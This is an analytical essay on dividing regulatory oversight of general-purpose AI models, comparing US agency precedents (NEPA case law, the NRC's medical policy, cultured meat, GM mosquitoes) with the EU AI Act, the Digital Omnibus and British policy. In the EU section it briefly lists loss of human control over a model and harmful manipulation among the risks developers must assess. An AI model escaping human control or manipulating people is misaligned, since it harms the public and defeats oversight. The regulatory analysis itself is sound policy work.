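Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the National Environmental Policy Act concerns the project in front of the agency. That project's effects count even if they occur elsewhere, as when run-off flows down a river and harms fish many miles away. But the agency need not consider harm from a separate project that somebody else builds or expands, even if the agency could foresee that harm, because the separate project breaks the legal chain of cause and effect. Kavanaugh also told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable choice about how far its review should extend.

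Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, thought the case simpler because the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway over what others would do with its cargo. Railways must carry any goods a customer reasonably asks them to, so the Board could not have kept the oil off the trains either. In a footnote, she drew the general rule that an agency's duty to study harms grows with its power to consider and prevent them. She thought the appeals court had wrongly read the Board's test of "public convenience and necessity" as broad enough to cover oil refining.

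According to Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025), the majority similarly ties the scope of review to an agency's power. For example, if a court finds that FERC may consider climate change when it licenses a pipeline, the environmental statement may have to cover climate change too. By this logic, a mandate limited to hazards would also spare the agency reviewing AI models any duty to study chest pain, whereas a public-interest test would make that duty hard to avoid.

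Kavanaugh's distinction between run-off and a separate project is harder to apply to AI. The health company's decision to offer a symptom checker with no doctor behind it looks like a refinery, since an independent business made the choice. The model's tendency to reassure anxious users looks more like run-off, because it arose in the developer's training and carries into every product built on the model. Both may have harmed the man with chest pain. Unlike a railway that has to accept all cargo, developers can turn customers away, forbid certain uses in their terms of service and train a model to decline requests. If the statute lets the agency require such measures, the agency has some power over downstream uses and, under Sotomayor's rule, some duty to study them.

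Both cases limit what outsiders can force an agency to study, but they don't stop it from choosing to study more. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, a later commentary, draws that second point from Kavanaugh's opinion. An agency that reviews AI models could still ask for medical test results if it wanted them for its own protection.

The cases give some protection against lawsuits that expand an agency's review. Kavanaugh described how courts had turned a modest duty to write a report into a means of blocking projects, so agencies that feared litigation wrote ever longer reports. The railway's report ran to more than 3,600 pages, although Sotomayor counted only 600 in the main text, with the rest in appendices and replies to comments. Congress capped such reports at 150 pages in 2023. If an AI statute requires the model agency to publish an assessment of each model's effects and lets anyone sue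 over gaps in it, the assessments will probably grow in the same way.

### Radiation and the doctor's judgement

An agency may also enter another agency's field to regulate one hazard and leave the rest of that field alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to do this in medicine since 1979. Hospitals use radioactive materials to find and destroy tumours, and these materials can injure patients, their families and nurses.

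The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a much wider role in medicine. According to the NRC's *Regulation of the Medical Uses of Radioisotopes*, which set out the 1979 policy, the FDA exempted radioactive drugs from its rules on new medicines between 1962 and 1975, and the atomic regulators judged whether those drugs were safe and effective. In 1975 the FDA ended the exemption, and the NRC gave up that work. A licensing regulator's role can therefore shrink as well as grow, although this one shrank only when a competent agency was ready to take over.

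The NRC then had to decide how much of medicine to supervise. It would continue to protect hospital workers and the public, but would regulate patients' radiation safety only where the risk justified it and voluntary standards were inadequate. It would also intrude as little as possible on medical judgement. The Commission believed it had the legal power to go further, but limited itself as a matter of policy. It was prepared to restrict doctors more where the danger to patients was greater. Diagnostic scans usually carry little risk, so it left the choice of patient, drug and dose to doctors in most cases. For radioactive treatments, which can damage healthy tissue or kill, it confined doctors to procedures the FDA had approved. It accepted that doctors would make mistakes, reasoning that even the tightest regulation would not prevent them all and that too much could make care worse.

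The NRC revised the policy after a long review. Under the new version (Federal Register, 2000), it "will not intrude into medical judgments affecting patients" unless the safety of workers or the public requires it. To protect patients, it mainly checks that they receive the radiation their doctor ordered. The medical profession and state licensing boards judge whether the doctor ordered the right treatment. By then the NRC had also stopped limiting doctors to FDA-approved uses.

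The exception for workers and the public lets the NRC override some medical decisions. A doctor may decide that a patient who has received a radioactive drug is well enough to go home, but NRC rules can keep the patient in hospital if going home would expose other people to more than a set dose. The purpose is to protect people other than the patient, and the limit is one that a physicist can measure.

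Some commenters on the policy objected even to this limited role. One argued that the NRC had too little medical experience to be involved at all. The Commission replied that statute determines which subject an agency counts as expert in. The reply is legally sound but not very reassuring, since a legislature can assign a subject to an agency without giving it anyone who understands it. Another commenter wanted the word "primarily" removed from the promise to check that treatment follows the doctor's orders. The NRC kept the word. It can change the limit, which is its own policy, and it said it would consider further controls if a new risk to patients appeared.

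The NRC was trying to move the line again in 2026. Its *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* proposes to loosen the medical rules in response to an executive order, and the NRC (2026) called it the most significant update to them in years. The ACR, the American radiologists' professional body, reported that the proposal would let a parent or spouse who understands the risk and agrees to care for a patient receive a higher radiation dose than other members of the public. People also disagree about what counts as radiation safety. Sometimes a radioactive drug leaks out of the vein into the surrounding tissue, which could be seen as either a clumsy injection or an accidental exposure to radiation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Bill would require NRC reporting of nuclear medicine extravasations*, members of Congress who wanted better reporting of such leaks complained that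 the NRC's own proposed rule relied on a "subjective standard".

Applied to AI, the NRC's policy would give a model agency a hazard-limited mandate and a rule for when it may enter other fields. Doctors at a hospital laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might have good reasons to want a model without biological safeguards. The agency could still refuse because the danger falls on people outside the hospital, which is also why the NRC can keep a patient in hospital. The agency would have no say in whether the laboratory used the model well.

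The NRC's check on doctors' orders also suggests a way to divide up the chest pain case. If the health company instructs the model to send everyone with chest pain to emergency care, but the model tells a man to lie down, the model has failed to follow instructions, which the model agency could reasonably test for in any model. If the company never gave such an instruction, the fault is medical and belongs to the medical regulator. In practice the division will often blur. A doctor's written order for a radioactive drug specifies the dose, but a company may tell a model little more than to be a helpful medical assistant. The company has then left the judgement to the model, so the agency has no professional judgement to respect.

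The NRC can stay out of most of medicine because other regulators already oversee it. It requires doctors to hold a state licence before they use radioactive materials, and it relies on the FDA's approval of medical devices. The bank in the example also has its own supervisor, but the election office may not. The agency reviewing AI models would also lack a unit, like radiation dose, for measuring how much a model helps a hacker, so it would have to defend its threshold every time it applied one.

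### Meat from a tank

Two American agencies had grounds to regulate meat grown from animal cells. The Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry, while the FDA oversees most other food and knows a good deal about growing cells because it regulates drug companies that do it. To make cultured chicken, a company takes cells from a bird or an egg, stores them in a bank, and multiplies them in tanks of nutrients until there are enough to harvest. It then turns them into something like a chicken fillet.

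The FDA and the Department of Agriculture divided oversight of cultured meat in a formal agreement in March 2019. The FDA oversees the cells from collection until harvest. During harvest, responsibility passes to the Department of Agriculture, which oversees processing and packaging and approves the labels. The FDA has to give the department the information it needs to decide whether the harvested cells may go into products that carry the department's mark of inspection. Neither agency needed a new statute, and each kept the work it already understood. In June 2023 the department allowed two companies, Upside Foods and Good Meat, to start producing cultured chicken for sale, after the FDA had finished its safety consultations with them.

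Which agency regulates the cells depends on the species as well as the stage of production. The agreement covers cells from animals whose meat the department already inspects, chiefly livestock and poultry. A company that grows salmon cells in the same kind of tank deals with the FDA throughout.

An AI version would put the handover at the model's release. The model agency would examine the model beforehand, and the medical, financial and electoral regulators would take over once a deployer had built it into a product. The FDA's duty to pass on information is worth copying, because a medical regulator could then use the model agency's records of the model's training and test results. Otherwise it would have to ask the health company, which may never have seen them.

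Harvest works as a boundary between regulators of cell-cultured chicken because it happens once and the cells do not go back in the tank. A developer may change a released AI model every few weeks, and a fine-tuner may train it further for medical use, which is like growing the cells further after harvest. If every change sends the model back to the agency that reviews models, that agency keeps a permanent role in every product, even though the boundary was meant to limit its role. If changes do not send it back, the approval soon covers a version nobody uses. Regulators could treat each version as a separate batch and make hospitals stay on the one they had checked. That would make clear who had examined what, but hospitals would have to wait for improvements, including security fixes.

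Also, only one agency takes over after harvest, whereas a released model goes to dozens of sectors at once, some of which have no regulator. A developer that runs the model on its own computers still controls it after release, so a hospital's regulator may depend on a company over which it has no power.

### One mosquito, two possible regulators

When the law classifies a product by its maker's claims, the maker helps choose its own regulator. American biotechnology policy has worked largely this way since June 1986, when the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials had considered whether genetic engineering needed a new law and decided that existing laws were enough. An engineered medicine would go to the FDA, an engineered pesticide to the EPA, and an engineered crop to the Department of Agriculture, with one agency taking the lead where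 several had jurisdiction. The government regulated the products of genetic engineering rather than the technique itself, which is close to what opponents of model-level rules now recommend for AI.

The British company Oxitec tested this arrangement with *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika. Its males carry a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood, or only their daughters in a later version. Male mosquitoes don't bite, so the company can release large numbers of them to mate with wild females and shrink the next generation.

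The FDA reviewed the mosquito first. Under American law a drug can be anything other than food that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and the FDA treated the added gene as a drug for the mosquito. In August 2016 it concluded that a trial in the Florida Keys would have no significant effect on the environment. Read literally, though, the definition would also make fly spray a drug, since killing an insect affects how its body functions. Like the EPA with "any air pollutant", the FDA had applied a definition to something its drafters had probably never pictured.

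In October 2017 the FDA issued guidance that divided mosquito-related products by their intended purpose. A product intended to control the mosquito population is a pesticide regulated by the EPA, while one intended to prevent disease in people or animals, or to reduce the amount of virus inside the mosquito, is a drug and stays with the FDA. Oxitec took a later version of its genetically modified mosquito to the EPA, which approved a trial in 2020, and releases in the Florida Keys began the following year.

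A company that promises fewer mosquitoes deals with the EPA, and one that promises less dengue deals with the FDA, even if the insect is identical. The two promises overlap, because the main reason for wanting fewer of these mosquitoes is that they spread disease. There is still a good argument for the rule, since customers rely on the promise and the agency can demand evidence that fits it, such as a count of mosquitoes or of sick people. The drawback was delay and uncertainty. The guidance came 31 years after the Framework, although for most of that time nobody needed an answer.

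A rule based on what a product's maker claims it does would easily classify the symptom checker, the loan adviser and the voter assistant, but not the model they run on, because users choose the purpose each time they ask a question. A man who asks the developer's own chatbot about his chest pain may get the same answer the symptom checker would have given him, although nobody offered him a medical product.

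Relying on companies' claims to decide who regulates a product also gives them a reason to be vague. The health company might rename its symptom checker a wellness guide and hope to avoid the medical regulator. A developer has a reason to do the opposite, because advertising its chatbot's skill with medical questions, tax returns and loans would attract users. Each advertisement could then give another regulator authority over the same model, and it would be hard to pick a lead agency when no single use predominates. Unlike an engineered mosquito, which does not gain a new ability after the EPA has approved it, a model can also become much better at diagnosis through an update while its description stays the same.

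### How the lines hold up

General-purpose models are hard to fit into these arrangements because their developers keep changing them and because they have no stated purpose. A line based on hazard is affected least, since a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on its stated purpose.

| What the line depends on | Who has used it | Where it breaks when the model keeps changing | Where it breaks when the model has no stated purpose |
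|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause:** a short chain from the agency's decision to the effect | FERC for wholesale prices; the railway board and the truck safety agency for environmental studies | An update can turn a deployer's fault into a developer's fault, or the reverse | When the public uses the model directly, no separate project breaks the chain |
| **Hazard:** a named danger that examiners can recognise and preferably measure | The NRC for radiation in medicine | Test results go out of date, and an update may bring a danger that is not on the list | The danger remains testable, but there may be no professional whose judgement the agency can leave alone |
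| **Stage:** an event that happens once and that everyone can see | The FDA and the Department of Agriculture for cultured meat | Every update reopens the earlier stage, so the first agency never fully hands over | Nobody can tell in advance which agency should receive the model |
| **Claim:** a statement by the maker of what the product is for | The FDA and the EPA for engineered mosquitoes | The model's abilities change while the claim stays the same | There is nothing to classify until a developer or deployer advertises a use |

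## How does the EU separate models from uses?

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly according to the hazards they pose, and finished products mainly according to the uses their makers state. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. National authorities supervise most of the products, and in medicine and finance these are usually the bodies that already oversaw the field. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which gave the AI Office power over some products and postponed the main rules on high-risk products until at least December 2027.

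### What the AI Office requires of a model

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model or a system and offers it under its own name. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that produces its answers. The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

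Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and that can spread widely through products built on them. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold is a weak measure of danger, but as Teichmann points out, developers know whether they have crossed it. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because many businesses use it. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

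A developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model in Europe. The Office can demand documents, run its own tests and, if it finds a serious risk, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Because the Office doesn't certify models, the health company has no government approval to advertise, so the public has less reason to blame the Office for a bad symptom checker.

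### Four named dangers

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cause the same trouble as a general safety test. It mentions public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so an ambitious AI Office could use it to examine how a model answers questions about chest pain. In practice the office's work is guided by a much narrower document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code describes how a developer can show that it meets its duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

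The Code requires its signatories to assess four dangers in every model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large groups or powerful people believe or do.

The first draft, in November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, for a total of six risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers might consider.

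Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to the Commission, arguing that a voluntary code could not make optional what legislators had agreed to include. Civil society groups made similar complaints. The Act's preamble supports their argument, since its examples of systemic risk include harmful bias, disinformation and damage to democratic processes.

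Companies had complained throughout that the drafts went further than the Act. Supporters of the shorter list could also point to the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to very capable models, whereas a crude credit-scoring program can discriminate just as badly as an advanced one. There is also a practical argument for the shorter list, because an examiner who has only the model cannot tell whether a loan decision is discriminatory. That depends on the applicants, the bank's rules and what the bank does with the model's answer.

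The final Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four dangers, and an appendix gives examples that include public mental health, discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The developer initially decides whether any of these is a systemic risk in its own model. The AI Office therefore has something close to a mandate limited to specific hazards, but only because of a code that the Commission can revise. The statute behind the Code is broader, and the Office can apply it directly to a company that hasn't signed the Code.

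The best argument for leaving discrimination out was that the Act's rules on uses would deal with it. In July 2025, those rules were due to cover credit scoring from August 2026. They are now due in December 2027, so for more than two years the Act will have no specific duty on discrimination in lending, either for models or for uses. Older equality and data protection laws still apply.

### Who supervises which use

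An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it falls under one of two lists. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, arrange for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

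The European Commission's *Article 74*, which gives the amended text, assigns each kind of system to a supervisor.

| Use | Place in the lists | What the entry covers | Usual supervisor | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Annex III, point 5 | Judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud | The financial supervisor, when a regulated institution provides or uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
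| Insurance | Annex III, point 5 | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | The financial supervisor, on the same condition | 2 December 2027 |
| Elections | Annex III, point 8 | Systems meant to influence a result or how people vote | The data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | AI that is a device or a safety component of one, where device law calls for outside assessment | The authority that enforces device law | 2 August 2028 |

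The device authority would oversee the symptom checker if the health company offers it for diagnosis. The bank's supervisor would oversee the loan adviser if the adviser judges whether applicants are creditworthy. That supervisor's role covers only AI connected with financial services, so a different authority would oversee the bank's recruitment software. The voter assistant could stop people from voting by giving a wrong deadline, but it probably isn't high-risk, because the election office means it to inform voters and the high-risk entry covers systems meant to influence them.

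These assignments are defaults. A member state may choose a different authority for medical devices or finance if it ensures coordination, so a company selling one product across the EU may deal with different kinds of regulator in different countries. Supervisors of the large banks under the European Central Bank (ECB) should pass the ECB any information relevant to its work. Otherwise, the Act tells member states to "facilitate coordination" between authorities but does not set up a body or procedure for this.

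Companies also do some of the sorting themselves. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is listed in Annex III, perhaps because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must then record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened that registration, but authorities can still ask to see the reasoning.

### Changing the purpose

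Article 25 covers companies further down the chain. Suppose a bank buys a general office chatbot and starts using it to score loan applicants. This change of purpose makes the system high-risk, and the Act now treats the bank as its provider, with all of a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The same happens to a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The rule is partly sensible because the bank's choice created the risk, but the bank may be unable to repair the model.

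The Omnibus tried to get the bank more help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to hand over enough documentation to assess the system, describe its known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The provider can now be fined for failing to do so. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot providers can be expected to add that statement to their terms of use, which would leave the bank with a provider's duties but no right to this help.

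A company that builds on the underlying model, as the health company did, is better placed because it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Free, open-source components are exempt from this rule unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the rule will work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer may never learn who is using it.

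Fine-tuning raises a similar question about when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model. Teichmann reports that scholars see this as one of the Act's significant grey areas. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a fine-tuner as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few hospitals or software firms will come near that figure, although much less training can change how a model answers medical questions.

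Article 25 also assumes that a business has changed the system's purpose. When a man at home asks a general chatbot about his chest pain, nobody becomes the provider of a medical system. He is not a deployer either, because the Act excludes personal use.

One rule in the Omnibus avoids this difficulty. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without much technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A general chatbot can therefore break the rule whatever its stated purpose. Legislators could write a similar rule for dangerous medical advice, but inspectors would find it much harder to apply because a bad answer about chest pain is harder to recognise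 than a banned image.

### When one company supplies the model and the product

The AI Office's biggest expansion into regulating uses came through Article 75. The 2024 Act already let the Office supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model inside it. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group and to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The preamble gives coherence and effectiveness as the reasons. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office may now inspect company premises, seal records, order a product off the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

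The line between models and uses has held in some fields because legislators listed those that the AI Office may not supervise. National authorities still supervise products under the Annex I laws, including medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. They also supervise systems that financial institutions provide. If a model developer sells its own symptom checker, the device authority supervises it, just as it would the health company's.

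Hiring, education and elections are not on that list. If a model developer sells its own exam-marking tool, the AI Office will have to judge whether the tool is accurate and fair enough for schools. The Office was set up to understand models, but it will be making education policy in a small way. Elections are an odder case because the Act normally gives systems that influence voters to a data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees of independence. But the exception for point 8 of Annex III covers only the administration of justice, so the AI Office takes over when a developer builds such a system on its own model. The Office belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians, and the Act's independence requirement for national supervisors was presumably meant to keep politicians away from this work.

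One financial product can end up with two supervisors. If the developer sells the bank a credit-scoring tool built on its own model, the exception doesn't apply, because it covers only systems provided by financial institutions. As the rules are worded, the AI Office supervises the developer, while the financial supervisor oversees how the bank uses the tool. If applicants complain, each supervisor can suspect that the fault lies in the part the other oversees. Platforms create a similar overlap, because the exceptions don't extend to AI inside very large platforms and search engines. If a search company built a regulated medical device into its search engine, both the AI Office and the device authority could cite the text to claim authority over it.

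The Omnibus has some procedures for such cases. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it won't. That is a long wait if the product is giving dangerous advice. An authority that is investigating a high-risk system and can't get information about the model inside it can also ask the Office to obtain that information.

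Other provisions make it harder for the authorities to share what they learn. The AI Office may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. Under the preamble, officials can use information gathered under the EU's law on online platforms in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and vice versa. These limits are understandable, because companies hand over more information when they know where it will go. But an AI Office inspector who discovers that a chatbot has been misleading voters may be unable to give the file to fellow Commission officials who enforce the platform law.

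### The dispute over medical devices

The longest argument over the Omnibus concerned Annex I. Its Section A lists product laws that apply alongside the AI Act, so a maker of medical devices must satisfy both. Section B lists laws, such as those on aviation, that have to incorporate the Act's requirements themselves, because almost none of those requirements apply directly to products under Section B. Disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that legislators had expected in late April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

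The compromise moved only machinery to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission may relax the AI Act's requirements where a Section A product law already protects people as well as the Act does. It must specify those cases by August 2027. An outside assessor can check a device against the AI Act and medical device law in one procedure.

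That did not settle the matter, because the Commission had already published a separate proposal to reform the medical device laws on 16 December 2025, as Trevino recounts in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. That proposal would also move devices to Section B. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

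The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, has campaigned against the move. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", with devices leaving the AI Act through a reform about something else. When the member states agreed their own position in December 2026, it again objected to weaker AI safety requirements. Its members earn money from inspections, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the Omnibus's own preamble supports its argument. The preamble explains that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements product laws without duplicating them.

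Device makers also have a reasonable case. Their products are already assessed for safety and performance, and a second set of documents for the same device costs money and may not protect anyone. A similar argument about overlapping laws for machinery was accepted in the preamble, which makes it harder to refuse for devices.

The dispute is more about which rules apply than who enforces them. The device authority would be in charge either way, since Article 74 already has it enforce the AI Act on devices. What patients might lose depends on which of the Act's provisions the Commission carries over. For machinery, the provisions it must carry over cover the maker's duties, such as risk management and incident reporting. They don't include Article 26, which requires deployers to supervise a system properly and, as Teichmann notes, to keep its logs for at least six months. If devices were treated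 the same way, the maker of a symptom checker would still have AI duties, but the hospital using it would no longer have those in Article 26 unless another law imposed them.

### An untested half

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Parliament had passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties for credit scoring, insurance and elections by sixteen months, and those for medical devices and other products by a year. According to the preamble, it did so because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check them.

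Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the delay, which leaves most of the requirements as they were. But it understates the change to the AI Office, which now supervises the products of the companies most likely to build both a leading model and applications that use it.

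The Act's rules on models are in operation, but most of its rules on uses are not. Nobody knows yet whether a device authority can judge a symptom checker built on a model the authority has never examined, or whether a bank that becomes a provider under Article 25 will get the help it needs. The AI Office's record of staying out of medicine and credit is weak evidence that the boundary between models and uses works, because the authorities that oversee those uses have had few AI cases that could test it. Pressure on the Office to step in may well grow in the meantime.

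The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin unless their design later changes significantly, so some may never face the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company with a symptom checker therefore has a reason to launch before August 2028 and to call every later change minor. When a newer model replaces the one underneath, the authority will have to decide whether the product's design has changed significantly, and the company may be the only one that knows what changed.

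## What do Britain and the United States do instead?

Britain and the United States have no general AI law like the EU's and leave most uses of AI to the regulators that already oversee each field. Britain relies on an institute to test the models themselves by agreement with their developers, but the institute can't stop a release. The United States began a voluntary review of leading models in June 2026, focused on their hacking ability, and in the same month used export controls to take two of them off the market.

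### Britain's existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government gave every regulator the same five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Parliament hasn't written these principles into law, so each regulator applies them through powers it already has. A regulator of personal data interprets fairness differently from a supervisor of lenders.

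The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the system. Lloyd explained why in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister's written answer about AI shopping assistants. AI has so many applications that "the vast majority" of it should be regulated where people use it, and data protection, competition, equality and online safety laws already apply there. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle, then the ministers for technology and business, asked 19 regulators to publish plans and report on them every year. They asked how each regulator would help firms innovate safely, which is not quite the same as asking which harms it is responsible for, so a regulator could publish an excellent plan and still treat symptom checkers as another regulator's responsibility.

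Four of the regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom oversees communications and online safety. The DRCF (2026) describes itself as a voluntary forum. In its *Call for Views* on AI agents, it told respondents that it is "not a standalone legal entity" and that anything they sent would count as sent to each of the four members. It therefore has no power of its own to investigate a company or to make a member take a case that the member thinks belongs elsewhere.

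Neither the medical device regulator nor the Electoral Commission is a member. Of the three products in the running example, only the loan adviser's main supervisor is a member. The ICO could look into all three if they handle personal data, but that wouldn't settle whether the advice about chest pain was sound.

### The letter about personal agents

A personal AI agent is software that acts for its user across many services, for instance by shopping, sending email or filling in forms, so a single consumer product can raise the same difficulty as a general-purpose model. In March 2026 the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* examined how such systems might develop. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), highlighted the DRCF paper's example of a shop's AI assistant that could concern all four DRCF regulators at once. According to Digital Watch's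 *The future of agentic AI*, agents expose gaps that sector-based regulation "was not built to address". The shop assistant is a case of overlap, but overlap can leave a gap in practice if each regulator waits for another to act.

On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they sent the *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (DRCF, 2026) to the Chancellor, the ministers responsible for digital policy and for business, and the minister for AI. The DRCF describes the letter as an update on the regulators' joint work and a statement of what they expect from firms.

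The regulators' warning is mostly about the companies. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". They ask firms to come to them early. A drug company must bring its product to a regulator before selling it, but the maker of a personal agent may not need general approval from anyone, and may talk to one regulator while neglecting the other three.

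Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, thinks the regulators have done better than ministers. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. He wants separate rules for these agents, because a mistake in a public service can have serious consequences and is corrected differently from a bad purchase. If a man asks his agent to register him to vote and it misses the deadline, the CMA might ask whether the company had misled him about what the agent could do, but no member of the Forum is responsible for whether he gets to vote.

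### Will Britain pass a law on models?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. As of early December 2026 the government has no plan to introduce them in the near future.

The British government's position hardened over the autumn. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of a Commons committee in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common safeguards through Britain's G20 presidency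 in 2027 before bringing in a domestic law.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter on 6 December, when he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because companies in the United States and China do most of the development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He feared that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. Constantin (2026) quotes him in the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

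The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, to which Narayan had written, disagrees. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs from three parties found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing and no power to halt a release, and developers do not have to report incidents. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models but is not a regulator. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily and need not act if its assessment differs from their own.

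AISI has no legal right to see the models, so its access depends heavily on goodwill. In a statement to Parliament in October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan reported that officials had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models.

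One of the committee's remedies, a statutory duty on AI developers "to prevent harm", would bring back the problem of the overall safety test. Bad advice about chest pain and an unfair loan are harms, so whoever enforced an unqualified duty would have to judge both. The MPs put the lack of any definition of harms and acceptable risks first among their ten gaps, and Parliament would need to define those terms before it passed the duty.

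Britain may acquire a narrower power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water and was before the House of Lords in the autumn. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

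If Smith is right, Britain could examine models under a cybersecurity law while its ministers reject an AI law. The subject of the Act would still limit the power somewhat, because British courts expect ministers to use a power for the purposes of the Act that grants it, as the House of Lords ruled in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). A minister who used a cybersecurity Act to demand a model's medical test scores would have a weak legal case.

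### One rule for developers or many rules for uses

Ministers who prefer to regulate AI where people use it have academic support. Wang and colleagues find model-level rules broad but shallow, and attribute this to the variety of purposes a general-purpose model can serve. Older AI systems mostly helped somebody make a decision. A program that ranks job applicants raises much the same concerns about bias and explanation as one that screens tenants, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable content, draft legal documents, where the concerns include invented facts and clients' secrets, or write software with security holes. A rule that covered all these uses would have to leave out the specific risks of each.

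They recommend that legislators regulate uses of AI and their effects, and rely sparingly on technical measures such as a model's size. They also want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain" of a use, including safeguards outside the AI system.

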